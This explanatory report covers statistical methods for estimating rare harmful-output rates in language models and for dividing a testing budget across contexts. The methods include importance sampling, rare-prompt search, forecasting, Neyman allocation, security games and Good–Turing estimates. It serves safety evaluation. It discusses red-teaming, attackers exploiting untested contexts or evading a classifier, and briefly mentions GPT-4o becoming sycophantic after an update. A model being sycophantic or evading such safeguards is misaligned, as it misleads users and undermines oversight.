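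In this small example, the real model can refuse a request or give one of two harmful answers. The last two columns show what a tester would expect from 1,000 draws of the altered version.

| Answer | Real model | Altered version | Weight of each | Number drawn | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Harmful answer 1 | 0.004% | 40% | 0.0001 | 400 | 0.04 |
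| Harmful answer 2 | 0.006% | 10% | 0.0006 | 100 | 0.06 |

The weights add up to 0.10, and dividing by 1,000 draws gives 0.0001, the correct rate of one in 10,000. A tester who drew 1,000 answers from the real model would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures.

The method goes wrong if the altered version makes only some failures more common. Suppose it gave the second harmful answer just as rarely as the real model does, in 0.006 percent of draws, so that the answer had a weight of 1. In 94 percent of experiments, that answer wouldn't appear among the 1,000 draws, and the estimate would be about 0.00004, less than half the true rate. If it appeared once, the estimate would be about ten times the true rate. The formula is right on average, but most testers would run the experiment only once. They would see hundreds of failures and have no reason to suspect they had missed the kind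 more common in the real model.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to harmful requests. They made an altered version of the model by comparing its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and adding a multiple of the difference while it wrote. Because this can push the altered version too far from the real one and make the importance weights unstable, they blended the two versions' word probabilities and could also switch back to the real model after the first part of an answer. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

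The experiments began with five small open-weight models and 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get past safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of requests, but when it gave 10,000 varied answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74 percent. In the same comparison, the share rose from 1.0 to 27.1 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 0.3 to 17.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B.

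The AI judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers as harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for 63 percent of requests. Olmo's much lower figure suggests the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but judging errors could still explain some of the increase.

Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the failure rates from brute-force sampling. Five hundred answers were enough for failure rates around one in 10,000. However, the comparison excluded requests that had produced no failures in 10,000 ordinary answers, so it can't show how accurate the method is for the rarest failures.

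Angell and colleagues also used the method to test how much the wording of a request matters. They had Grok-3 write 25 versions of each of 309 requests, without trying to get past the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28 percent in the worst version. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to another, and translating the request into another language could change the rate just as much.

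Angell and colleagues' method requires access to a model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude. They tested it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering. Building the altered version of the model also requires examples of the failure, which may be hard to find if the failure is very rare. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by retraining the model towards the failure, using a substitute measure that gives useful feedback before any failure has occurred.

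Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. They chose events whose true probability they could work out independently, such as whether particular tokens appear in the output. For token events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting retraining. On GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, 95 percent of estimates for events that rare were typically within about a factor of 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but nobody has shown that the method works as well for vaguer events such as "gives dangerous advice".

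In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the real model rather than an altered version. They have it start many answers and regularly shift computing effort to the unfinished ones that seem, from the model's internal activity, most likely to end in the failure.

### Searching for rare requests

Repeating or altering answers doesn't help if the tester lacks the request that triggers the failure. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes a simple version of this problem, which is to estimate how often a particular rare token will be the model's top choice for the next token, given random inputs from a known source. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that methods that search through possible inputs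 often find none that trigger the rarest tokens, and then give a probability estimate of zero.

An estimate of zero for a failure that does occur could lead a developer to omit a safeguard, while an estimate that is too high wastes effort on false alarms. Parulekar and Liu show that the best method depends on how a tester weighs these two errors. Their own method, which uses the model's internal activity, did well when the errors counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, an older method that tends to overestimate rare events could do better.

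In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare prompts that make a model write at enormous length or repeat itself endlessly. They do this without access to the model's internal workings. These failures mainly waste money and computing, but they are easy to study because a program can measure how close each answer comes to failing.

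Their method, RareTrap, reaches a rare failure in stages. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the tenth that drew the longest answers. It makes small changes to those prompts until it has 1,000 that all draw answers at least that long, then again keeps the top tenth. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About 33.5 percent of the last group reached the target of 20,000, so the estimated probability was

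0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about one prompt in 3,000. The search used 3,700 prompts. The same number of purely random prompts would have produced about one such answer, which is hardly enough for an estimate.

RareTrap triggered the failures in all 12 models that Eshra and colleagues tested. With the same source of prompts, the estimated chance of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.03 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100 percent for Phi-4-reasoning. But those prompts were random strings of 40 tokens, chosen with the help of a small language model, and few people would type anything like them. Using a different model to choose them sometimes changed an estimate more than fiftyfold. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often the failures happen in real use.

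The method could in principle start from real conversations, but it would need a way to make small changes that keep a request realistic, and a score that rises as an answer gets closer to harm. Length works as that score for runaway answers. Scoring how close an answer with a correct drug dose is to one with a dangerous dose is harder when the model gives no sign of uncertainty.

OpenAI has also introduced LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find useful data for safety evaluation. A targeted search of logs can find more failures for the same amount of reading, but testers can estimate a failure rate from the results only if they know how likely the search was to select each conversation.

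### Forecasting from the worst requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures that may not have occurred in any test. For each request, they measure the probability that the model gives a certain bad answer, even if it normally refuses. The highest of these probabilities tends to grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases:

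−log Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k)

Here Q(n) is the probability exceeded by only one request in n, and c and k are constants estimated from the ten highest values in the test.

Suppose the worst request in 100 typically has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of drawing the bad answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the worst request in 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2 percent and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 percent. A developer could therefore expect the bad answer to appear at launch even if the model had refused all 1,000 test requests.

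Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72 percent of forecasts for the worst request were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, while a simpler statistical method did so in 72 percent. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request is very dangerous, because small chances add up over many requests.

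To save computation, most of their tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, but a model can express the same information in many other ways. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates to remove this weakness and found that results from 30 percent of their reworded requests predicted the worst cases in the other 70 percent well. This was probably an easy test, because they appear to have split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the larger group would have had another version of itself in the smaller one.

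Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and later requests come from the same source. This was true in their misuse experiments because one AI model wrote all the requests. But real users find new uses for a model, and attackers change tactics when an attempt fails. The forecast can extend from 1,000 requests to 100,000 of the same kind, but it does not cover kinds of requests that the test left out.

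### Contexts missing from the sample

Reweighting can correct for a context that testers have sampled too heavily or too lightly. Suppose 0.1 percent of conversations are in a certain language. A developer tests 10,000 of them, along with 10,000 from the rest of its traffic, and finds failure rates of 0.5 percent and 0.1 percent. The overall rate is then

0.001 × 0.5% + 0.999 × 0.1% ≈ 0.1004%

If the developer hasn't sampled the language at all, there is nothing to reweight. In the formula for importance sampling, q is zero, and no weight can turn an absence of observations into an estimate. More generally, if testers have left out a share e of all traffic,

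overall failure rate = (1 − e) × r + e × f

where r is the rate in the traffic they sampled and f is the unknown rate in the rest. With e at 20 percent and r at 0.1 percent, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.08 to 20.08 percent. Most of that range is implausible, but the reasons for thinking so have to come from outside the sample.

Those reasons may be good, since the same model often serves both groups of users and much of its safety training carries over. Zhang and colleagues' predictions for untested languages were much better than chance, but they relied on the languages being broadly similar. A developer that applies its ChatGPT results to a hospital's product similarly assumes that the two settings are alike, and the hospital's instructions, files and patients may all make that assumption wrong.

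Williams and colleagues warn that old conversations also may not trigger failures that depend on a model's new abilities. For instance, conversations from before Anthropic introduced its research mode would have contained very little of the internet-based research that followed. Replaying more old conversations would measure old uses more precisely, but it wouldn't make the sample more representative of new ones.

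Even a small sample from the missing context can rule out high failure rates. If business customers let a developer replay 300 typical conversations and the model handled them all correctly, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate in business use would be about 1 percent. Replaying another 30 million consumer chats wouldn't provide a bound for business use.

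## How should a limited testing budget be divided?

A few hundred tests in an unsampled context can be more useful than millions in a familiar one, but a developer with thousands of contexts still has to decide how many tests to run in each. The best rule for dividing them depends on whether the goal is to estimate a failure rate, limit accidents, or resist attackers. The number of tests these rules assign to a small context can differ by a factor of several hundred.

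### Testing in proportion to use

The simplest rule, popularised by John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, is to divide effort according to an operational profile, which lists everything a system does and the probability of each operation. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) recommends this for both development and testing. If a deadline cuts testing short, the operations people use most will already have had the most tests.

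Musa, the rule's best-known advocate, later gave an example in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*. A telephone service that forwarded calls had a budget of 500 test cases, and fax calls got 85 of them because they made up 17 percent of its use. Musa also adjusted how often the tests ran to allow for critical operations, so he didn't base testing on use alone.

AT&T used Musa's methods on a switching system, and problems reported by customers fell tenfold between two releases while system testing took half as long. Musa estimated the running cost at 0.1 to 3 percent of a project's budget. Other changes between the releases may have contributed to the improvements, and Musa sold courses in the methods.

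OpenAI's deployment simulation applies the same idea to chatbots, using a random sample of real conversations as the profile. In the hypothetical service with contexts A, B and C, dividing 10,000 tests in proportion to traffic would give A 9,000, B 990 and C ten. If all ten tests in C passed, that would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent there.

Many software testers instead look for bugs where they expect to find them, for instance at the limits of what a program accepts. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares this approach with testing in proportion to use, based on how often a program would still fail after testers had fixed everything they found. That is a better measure than the number of bugs found, because one bug may cause far more failures than another.

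In their model, several groups of inputs make the program fail, and a single fix removes each group. Group i causes a failure in a fraction qᵢ of real uses, and a fault-seeking test hits it with probability dᵢ. In the simplest version, the expected failure rate after T tests is

testing in proportion to use: Σ qᵢ × (1 − qᵢ)^T

fault-seeking: Σ qᵢ × (1 − dᵢ)^T

because a group survives only if all T tests miss it. With one group, fault-seeking is better whenever d is greater than q. If fault-seeking tests cost more, the tester should first multiply d and q by the number of tests of each kind that the budget allows.

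With many groups, the better method can change as testing goes on. In one example, one group causes a failure in 1 of every 1,000 uses, and 19 others each cause a failure in 1 of every 10,000. The fault-seekers divide their tests equally among 20 parts of the program. They have a good idea of what triggers the big group but almost no idea what triggers the small ones. The table shows the expected number of failures per 10,000 uses.

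| Tests so far | Testing in proportion to use | Fault-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 29 |
| 400 | 25.0 | 22.6 |
| 1,318 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 19 |

The testers looking for faults soon find the big group, but nearly all their tests after that are wasted. Frankl and colleagues also describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which testers fix one trivial bug after another and never reach the ones that matter to users.

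Testing in proportion to use is very unlikely to find extremely rare failures, so fault-seeking is the only hope of removing them. But fault-seeking can't show that they are gone, because its results don't measure how often the program fails in real use. A developer that wants both to remove rare failures and to know its failure rate therefore needs both kinds of test.

The comparison has two limits that matter for AI. It assumes that fixes never cause new failures, but retraining a language model can cause them, as the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic did. It also ignores how severe failures are. Frankl and colleagues suggest that testers could apply the analysis separately at each level of severity, which would keep many minor bugs from outweighing a dangerous one.

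### Estimating an overall failure rate

A developer that only wants a precise estimate of its overall failure rate should follow traffic closely but not exactly. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the best division in 1934. Each context gets tests in proportion to

traffic × standard deviation of the results in that context

For pass/fail tests, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the failure rate. It is highest if the model fails half the time. It is zero if the model always passes, and tests after the first would then add no information.

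*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows how to reach this division one test at a time. If w is a context's traffic multiplied by its standard deviation, and n is the number of tests it has had, one more test there reduces the uncertainty of the overall estimate in proportion to w² / (n(n + 1)). Always giving the next test to the context with the largest reduction produces the best division for any budget.

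Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1 percent in A and B and 5 percent in C. Neyman's rule then gives A 8,947 tests, B 984 and C 69. C gets about seven times as many as it would if tests were divided by traffic, but still under 1 percent of the total. The standard error of the overall estimate falls only slightly, from 0.0323 to 0.0318 percentage points. If the developer wants to estimate total harm instead, and a failure in C is 100 times as severe as one elsewhere, C's allocation rises to 4,084 tests.

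The rule requires standard deviations that nobody knows before testing. A small pilot in each context can provide estimates, but these can be badly wrong when failures are rare. If C's failure rate is 1 percent, 20 pilot tests have an 82 percent chance of finding no failures. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and C would get no more tests.

Morikawa and colleagues compared ways of dividing tests in a simulation with five groups, whose error rates ranged from 2 to 35 percent. Two methods that relied on small pilots had squared errors between 3.8 and 79 times those of the ideal division. Testing every group equally was only 36 to 49 percent worse than the ideal. Their own method randomly draws a plausible value for each uncertain standard deviation before choosing the next test, so it keeps returning to groups whose standard deviations remain uncertain. It stayed within about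 15 percent of the ideal.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller, cheaper model instead of a pilot. The smaller model answers each question ten times, and if its answers disagree, the question is probably hard for the larger model too. The paper sorts 3,000 exam questions into five groups by how much these answers disagree, then compares several ways of dividing the testing budget among the groups. The table shows each division's squared error as a percentage of the error from random sampling, averaged over five budgets.

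| Division of tests among groups | Squared error |
|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| In proportion to the square root of size | 86.3% |
| Liu and colleagues' estimate of Neyman's rule | 83.7% |
| Neyman's rule with the true standard deviations | 82.8% |

Across four sets of questions, the method needed an average of 22.9 percent fewer expert labels than random sampling to reach the same precision, which is a useful saving when experts are expensive. But exam questions have answers that a program can check, and a small model's disagreements may poorly predict rare, harmful failures in a large one.

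Neyman's rule also gives small contexts no special protection. Morikawa and colleagues warn that optimising one average can leave few tests for groups that matter for safety or fairness.

### Limiting accidental harm

The developer of the hypothetical service may care less about its average than about how much harm its tests have not ruled out. For a context with traffic t, severity s and n clean tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound on daily harm of 3ts/n. The developer would then divide the 10,000 tests among contexts to minimize the sum of these bounds.

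One extra test lowers a context's bound by about 3ts/n². If the reduction would be larger in C than in A, moving a test from A to C lowers the total. The developer can keep improving the division in this way until the reduction is the same everywhere. At that point n² is proportional to ts, so each context gets tests in proportion to

√(traffic × severity)

Traffic times severity is 900,000 for A, 99,000 for B and 100,000 for C. The square roots are about 949, 315 and 316, and dividing 10,000 tests in proportion to them gives 6,006 to A, 1,992 to B and 2,002 to C. The table compares this division with others, assuming that no test finds a problem.

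| Division of 10,000 tests | A | B | C | Total upper bound on daily harm | Highest upper bound on any failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's original choice | 9,000 | 900 | 100 | 3,630 | 3% |
| By traffic | 9,000 | 990 | 10 | about 26,500 | 26% |
| By traffic × severity | 8,189 | 901 | 910 | 989 | 0.33% |
| Equal | 3,334 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 989 | 0.09% |
| By √(traffic × severity) | 6,006 | 1,992 | 2,002 | 749 | 0.15% |

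The square-root rule cuts the total bound from 3,630 to about 750. Nearly all of the reduction comes from C, whose bound falls from 3,000 to 150. A gets a third fewer tests, which raises its bound only from 300 to 450. Equal testing does almost as well as the best division, but testing by traffic does far worse because it leaves the most severe failures almost untested.

Taking the square root also reduces the effect of mistakes about severity. If a failure in C were no worse than one in A, the rule would give C 244 tests instead of 2,002, so a hundredfold error in severity changes the allocation only about eightfold. The developer still needs a severity scale. Yu and colleagues recommend borrowing from fields that already grade severity, such as trauma medicine and computer security, and specifying whether each level is one step worse than the last or many times worse. Without that explanation,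 a developer using a scale from 1 to 5 might treat a death as only five times as bad as an insult.

Tests may also cost more in some contexts. If a test costs c, the developer should divide traffic × severity by c before taking the square root. Suppose the budget is $10,000 and a test costs $1 in A or B but $25 in C, where a specialist has to judge the answer. C should then get 222 tests, which use more than half the money, and the total bound rises to about 2,430. When tests in a context cost more, the developer should therefore run fewer of them but spend more on that context overall. A fixed cost, such as hiring translators, would not change how the remaining money should be divided among the contexts tested, but it could make a tiny context too expensive to test at all.

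These results depend on the strong assumptions that the tests are independent and typical of their contexts, and that none finds a failure. The formula also assumes that clean results in A are no evidence about C, although the same model serves both. If safety in one language partly predicts safety in another, as Zhang and colleagues found, C needs fewer tests of its own. But if the model has already failed in similar contexts, C should get more tests than the formula suggests.

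The upper bounds also stand in for true failure rates, which may be far lower. Each bound holds with 95 percent confidence, but the confidence that all three hold is only about 86 percent. Tests that find no failures reduce uncertainty but don't make the model safer. Harm falls only if a test finds a problem and the developer fixes it, or if the developer delays a release because of poor results.

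### When an attacker chooses the context

Attackers look for failures deliberately, so a context's existing traffic doesn't determine whether they target it. Suppose an attacker can use any of the three contexts and would gain equally from a failure in each. The attacker would do best to choose the context with the highest failure rate, so the developer should make the highest upper bound on the failure rate as low as possible. Moving tests to the least tested context lowers that bound until all three contexts have the same number of tests. With about 3,333 tests and no failures in each context, every upper bound is about 1 in 1,100, regardless of traffic.

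If an attacker would gain more from some failures than others, the developer should allocate tests in proportion to the gain. Suppose a failure in C is worth 100 times as much to the attacker as one in A or B. The developer should then run 9,804 tests in C and 98 in each of the others. But 98 tests in A could not rule out as many as 27,500 accidental failures a day there. Preparing only for attackers can be as bad for ordinary users as testing only by traffic, so a developer that worries about both needs a compromise. When the gains are equal, a compromise sacrifices little. Switching from the square-root rule to equal testing raises the bound on accidental harm by about a third, and switching back raises the bound on the attacker's best option by about two-thirds.

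Economists and computer scientists study such problems as security games, in which a defender commits limited resources and an attacker observes them before choosing a target. Suppose one guard protects two buildings, worth 1 and 3 to a thief who gets nothing if the guard is there. If the guard always stays at the more valuable building, the thief is certain to get 1 from the other. The guard does best by spending three-quarters of nights, chosen at random, at the more valuable building and the rest at the other, so that the thief can expect only 0.75 from either.

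The US Coast Guard began scheduling patrols in the port of Boston with a security-game program called PROTECT in 2011. Its designers, Eric Shieh, Bo An and colleagues, reported in 2012 that a Coast Guard team whose job was to think like attackers judged the new patrols a stronger deterrent than the old ones, without using more boats. This is encouraging, but it is based on expert judgement rather than a count of attacks prevented.

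A port patrol protects a pier only while it is there, but a fix to a model usually stays in place, so AI developers have less reason to randomise their tests than a port has to randomise its patrols. Randomness is more useful for deciding which live conversations to review, because an attacker who knew that nobody reviewed a certain language would use that language. Security games also usually assume that the attacker knows where the defences are weak. A real attacker has to search for gaps in a model, so testing all contexts equally may be too cautious if obscure ones take much longer to find.

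Testing every context equally also becomes impractical when there are many. Anthropic found more than 3,000 work tasks on Claude.ai, so a budget of 10,000 tests would allow about three per task. A task that passes all three could still have a failure rate of up to 63 percent. Dividing each task by language would leave most combinations with no tests. An attacker can also invent a context not on the developer's list.

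### Failures that nobody has seen yet

A tester can estimate how likely the next test is to reveal a new type of failure without listing all the types in advance. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of tests

If 4,000 tests have revealed 12 types of failure that each occurred only once, the next test has about a 0.3 percent chance of revealing another new type. This is because a test picked at random from the 4,000 has a 12 in 4,000 chance of having revealed a type that no other test did, and the next test should have about the same chance.

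On a service with a million conversations a day, 0.3 percent would mean about 3,000 failures a day of types that no test had shown, provided the tests resembled real use. The estimate doesn't measure how severe those failures would be or cover contexts that the testers never sampled.

The estimate is also imprecise, since another 4,000 tests might easily reveal nine or 15 such types instead of 12. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the estimate to study training data, gives a guaranteed margin of error that holds no matter how common or rare the types are. With 4,000 tests and 95 percent confidence, that margin is about 8 percentage points, far too wide for an estimate of 0.3 percent. Typical errors are much smaller, but reducing the guaranteed margin to 0.3 points would take nearly 3 million tests.

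In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought this approach to fuzzing, in which one program feeds another many automatically generated inputs to expose its faults. He compares a tester to an ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest and finds many species only once. Those rare finds are the best clue to how many species remain undiscovered. In software, a "species" might be a path through the program's code.

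Böhme fuzzed six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found the estimates reasonably accurate, with errors that shrank as testing continued. This is encouraging because the formula assumes random sampling, while the fuzzer built new inputs from its earlier successes. Red-teamers also build on their successes, but they change tactics less regularly than a fuzzer, so the result may not carry over to them.

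Good–Turing estimates could also help divide a budget. Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 open-source projects and gave each project roughly the same amount of time. Böhme considered this wasteful, because the tests stopped finding anything new in some projects within hours but kept finding new things in others for days. Similarly, if an AI developer ran 1,000 tests in one context and saw eight types of failure once each, and ran 1,000 in another and saw one type once, the next test would be about eight times as likely to find a new type of failure in the first context. The developer should still consider severity, since eight new ways to misformat a table may matter less than one new way to leak a password.

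*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how the estimate can help even if no test has found a failure. The tester records types of behaviour instead of types of failure. A failure would be a new type of behaviour, so its probability can't exceed the estimated chance of new behaviour. This works well for paths through code, which a program can record automatically. For a chatbot, somebody would have to decide what counts as a new type of behaviour, and broad categories would make the remaining risk look small.

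A developer that checks the estimate after every batch and stops when it looks low will also tend to stop at a misleadingly low point, because the estimate rises and falls by chance. The stopping rule from Li and colleagues avoids this by using an upper bound that holds simultaneously at every point in testing.

Their method uses an imaginary gambler. In a simplified version, the gambler starts with $1 and bets 99 percent of the money on each test that no new type of failure will appear, at odds that would be fair if the chance of one were 1 percent. Each test without a new type multiplies the money by 1.01. If the true chance were always 1 percent or more, the gambler would have at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20, so reaching it is good evidence that the chance is lower. That takes 302 tests without a new type, almost the same number as the rule of three gives. A single new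 type would leave the gambler with 1 percent of the money. Li and colleagues therefore average over bets of all sizes and over gamblers who start later, when testers have already found the common types.

On a set of real sessions with coding agents, the method's bounds were tighter than Good–Turing bounds corrected for repeated checking, and even tighter than an uncorrected Good–Turing bound, which is valid for only one check. The method can also use a cheap AI grader for some of the labels. It can handle tests that over-represent some contexts, if the tester knows by how much, so a developer could test C heavily and still get a valid result for the whole service.

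Few safety benchmarks are designed to find new types of failure. Of the 210 Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only for risks their designers already understood, and just two test for entirely unforeseen ones.

### Ways to widen coverage

The simplest protection for small contexts is a minimum number of tests in each. Morikawa and colleagues recommend one, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes one in its procedure for dividing human labels among groups. A minimum prevents unlucky pilot results from excluding a context, and it uses little of the budget if there are only a few contexts.

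Setting a minimum number of tests for every context becomes expensive when there are thousands of contexts. Giving 300 tests to each of the 2,400 rarest tasks on Claude.ai would take 720,000 tests, and the failure rate of a task that passed all 300 could still be as high as about 1 percent. The tests would cost $72,000 if software could run and grade each one for 10 cents, or $7.2 million if an expert had to spend $10 worth of time on each answer. A minimum of 30 tests per task would cost a tenth as much, but the failure rate of a task that passed all 30 could still be as high as 9.5 percent. The developer could also group tasks that are likely to fail for the same reason and set a minimum for each group, at the risk of missing a failure confined to one task. Grouping is probably better for low-severity tasks, while tasks such as advice on drug doses justify their own minimum.

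Automated scenario generation reduces the cost of writing tests. Eshra and colleagues describe Bloom, an Anthropic tool that generates many scenarios to measure how often a specified behaviour occurs and how severe it is. A developer could use such a tool to test a new product that has no conversations to replay, but someone has to check whether the scenarios resemble real use. Automated red-teaming has a related weakness. Eshra and colleagues point out that it concentrates on prompts that succeed, so it shows how a model can fail but not how likely the failure is.

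Generated tests can also be faulty, as some of Emmerson and colleagues' rewritten tests were, but repetition can be a bigger problem. Kaur calculates that 1,000 scenarios in families of 25 similar ones may be worth only about 290 independent tests, so a run with no failures would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Asking people who know the context to suggest new ideas would help much more than generating another thousand variations on the same ones. Human checking may therefore be the main expense, even if the computing is almost free.

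A developer can pay outsiders bounties for the failures they find, and could offer more for failures in neglected languages or products. Gray Swan's competitions are good evidence that prizes can direct testers' effort. The reward has to cover the time spent searching. If a day's work is worth $300 to a skilled tester and has a 5 percent chance of success, the tester needs about $6,000 per finding to break even. If a neglected context has many failures, the chance of success will be higher and a smaller reward will be enough.

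A bounty that attracts no claims is hard to interpret. The model might be safe in that context, or perhaps nobody who speaks the language has heard about the offer. A competition on the organiser's own platform, such as Gray Swan's, is more informative because the organiser can also count failed attempts, though the success rate still depends on the entrants' skill.

When testing a context would cost too much, the developer can limit use there. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing estimation, which covers situations that never occurred in a sample, to those that occurred too rarely to support a reliable judgement. It links the resulting estimate to rules for when a system should decline to answer. A chatbot could similarly refuse to recommend drug doses in an untested language, or refer the user to a person.

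Closing context C would prevent the harm that the original tests leave possible, up to 3,000 units a day, but it would also turn away 1,000 conversations, most or all of which might have gone well. Some of those users might switch to another company's model with even less testing. Requiring a human check, or blocking only the most dangerous requests, would preserve more of the benefit than closing the context.

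The system also has to recognise the context it is meant to block. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of the conversations in C and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of all others. Each day it would block 900 conversations from C and 999 from elsewhere, and let 100 from C through. An attacker would try to be among those 100. Removing a feature from a product avoids the classification problem, but also takes the feature away from everyone who was using it safely.
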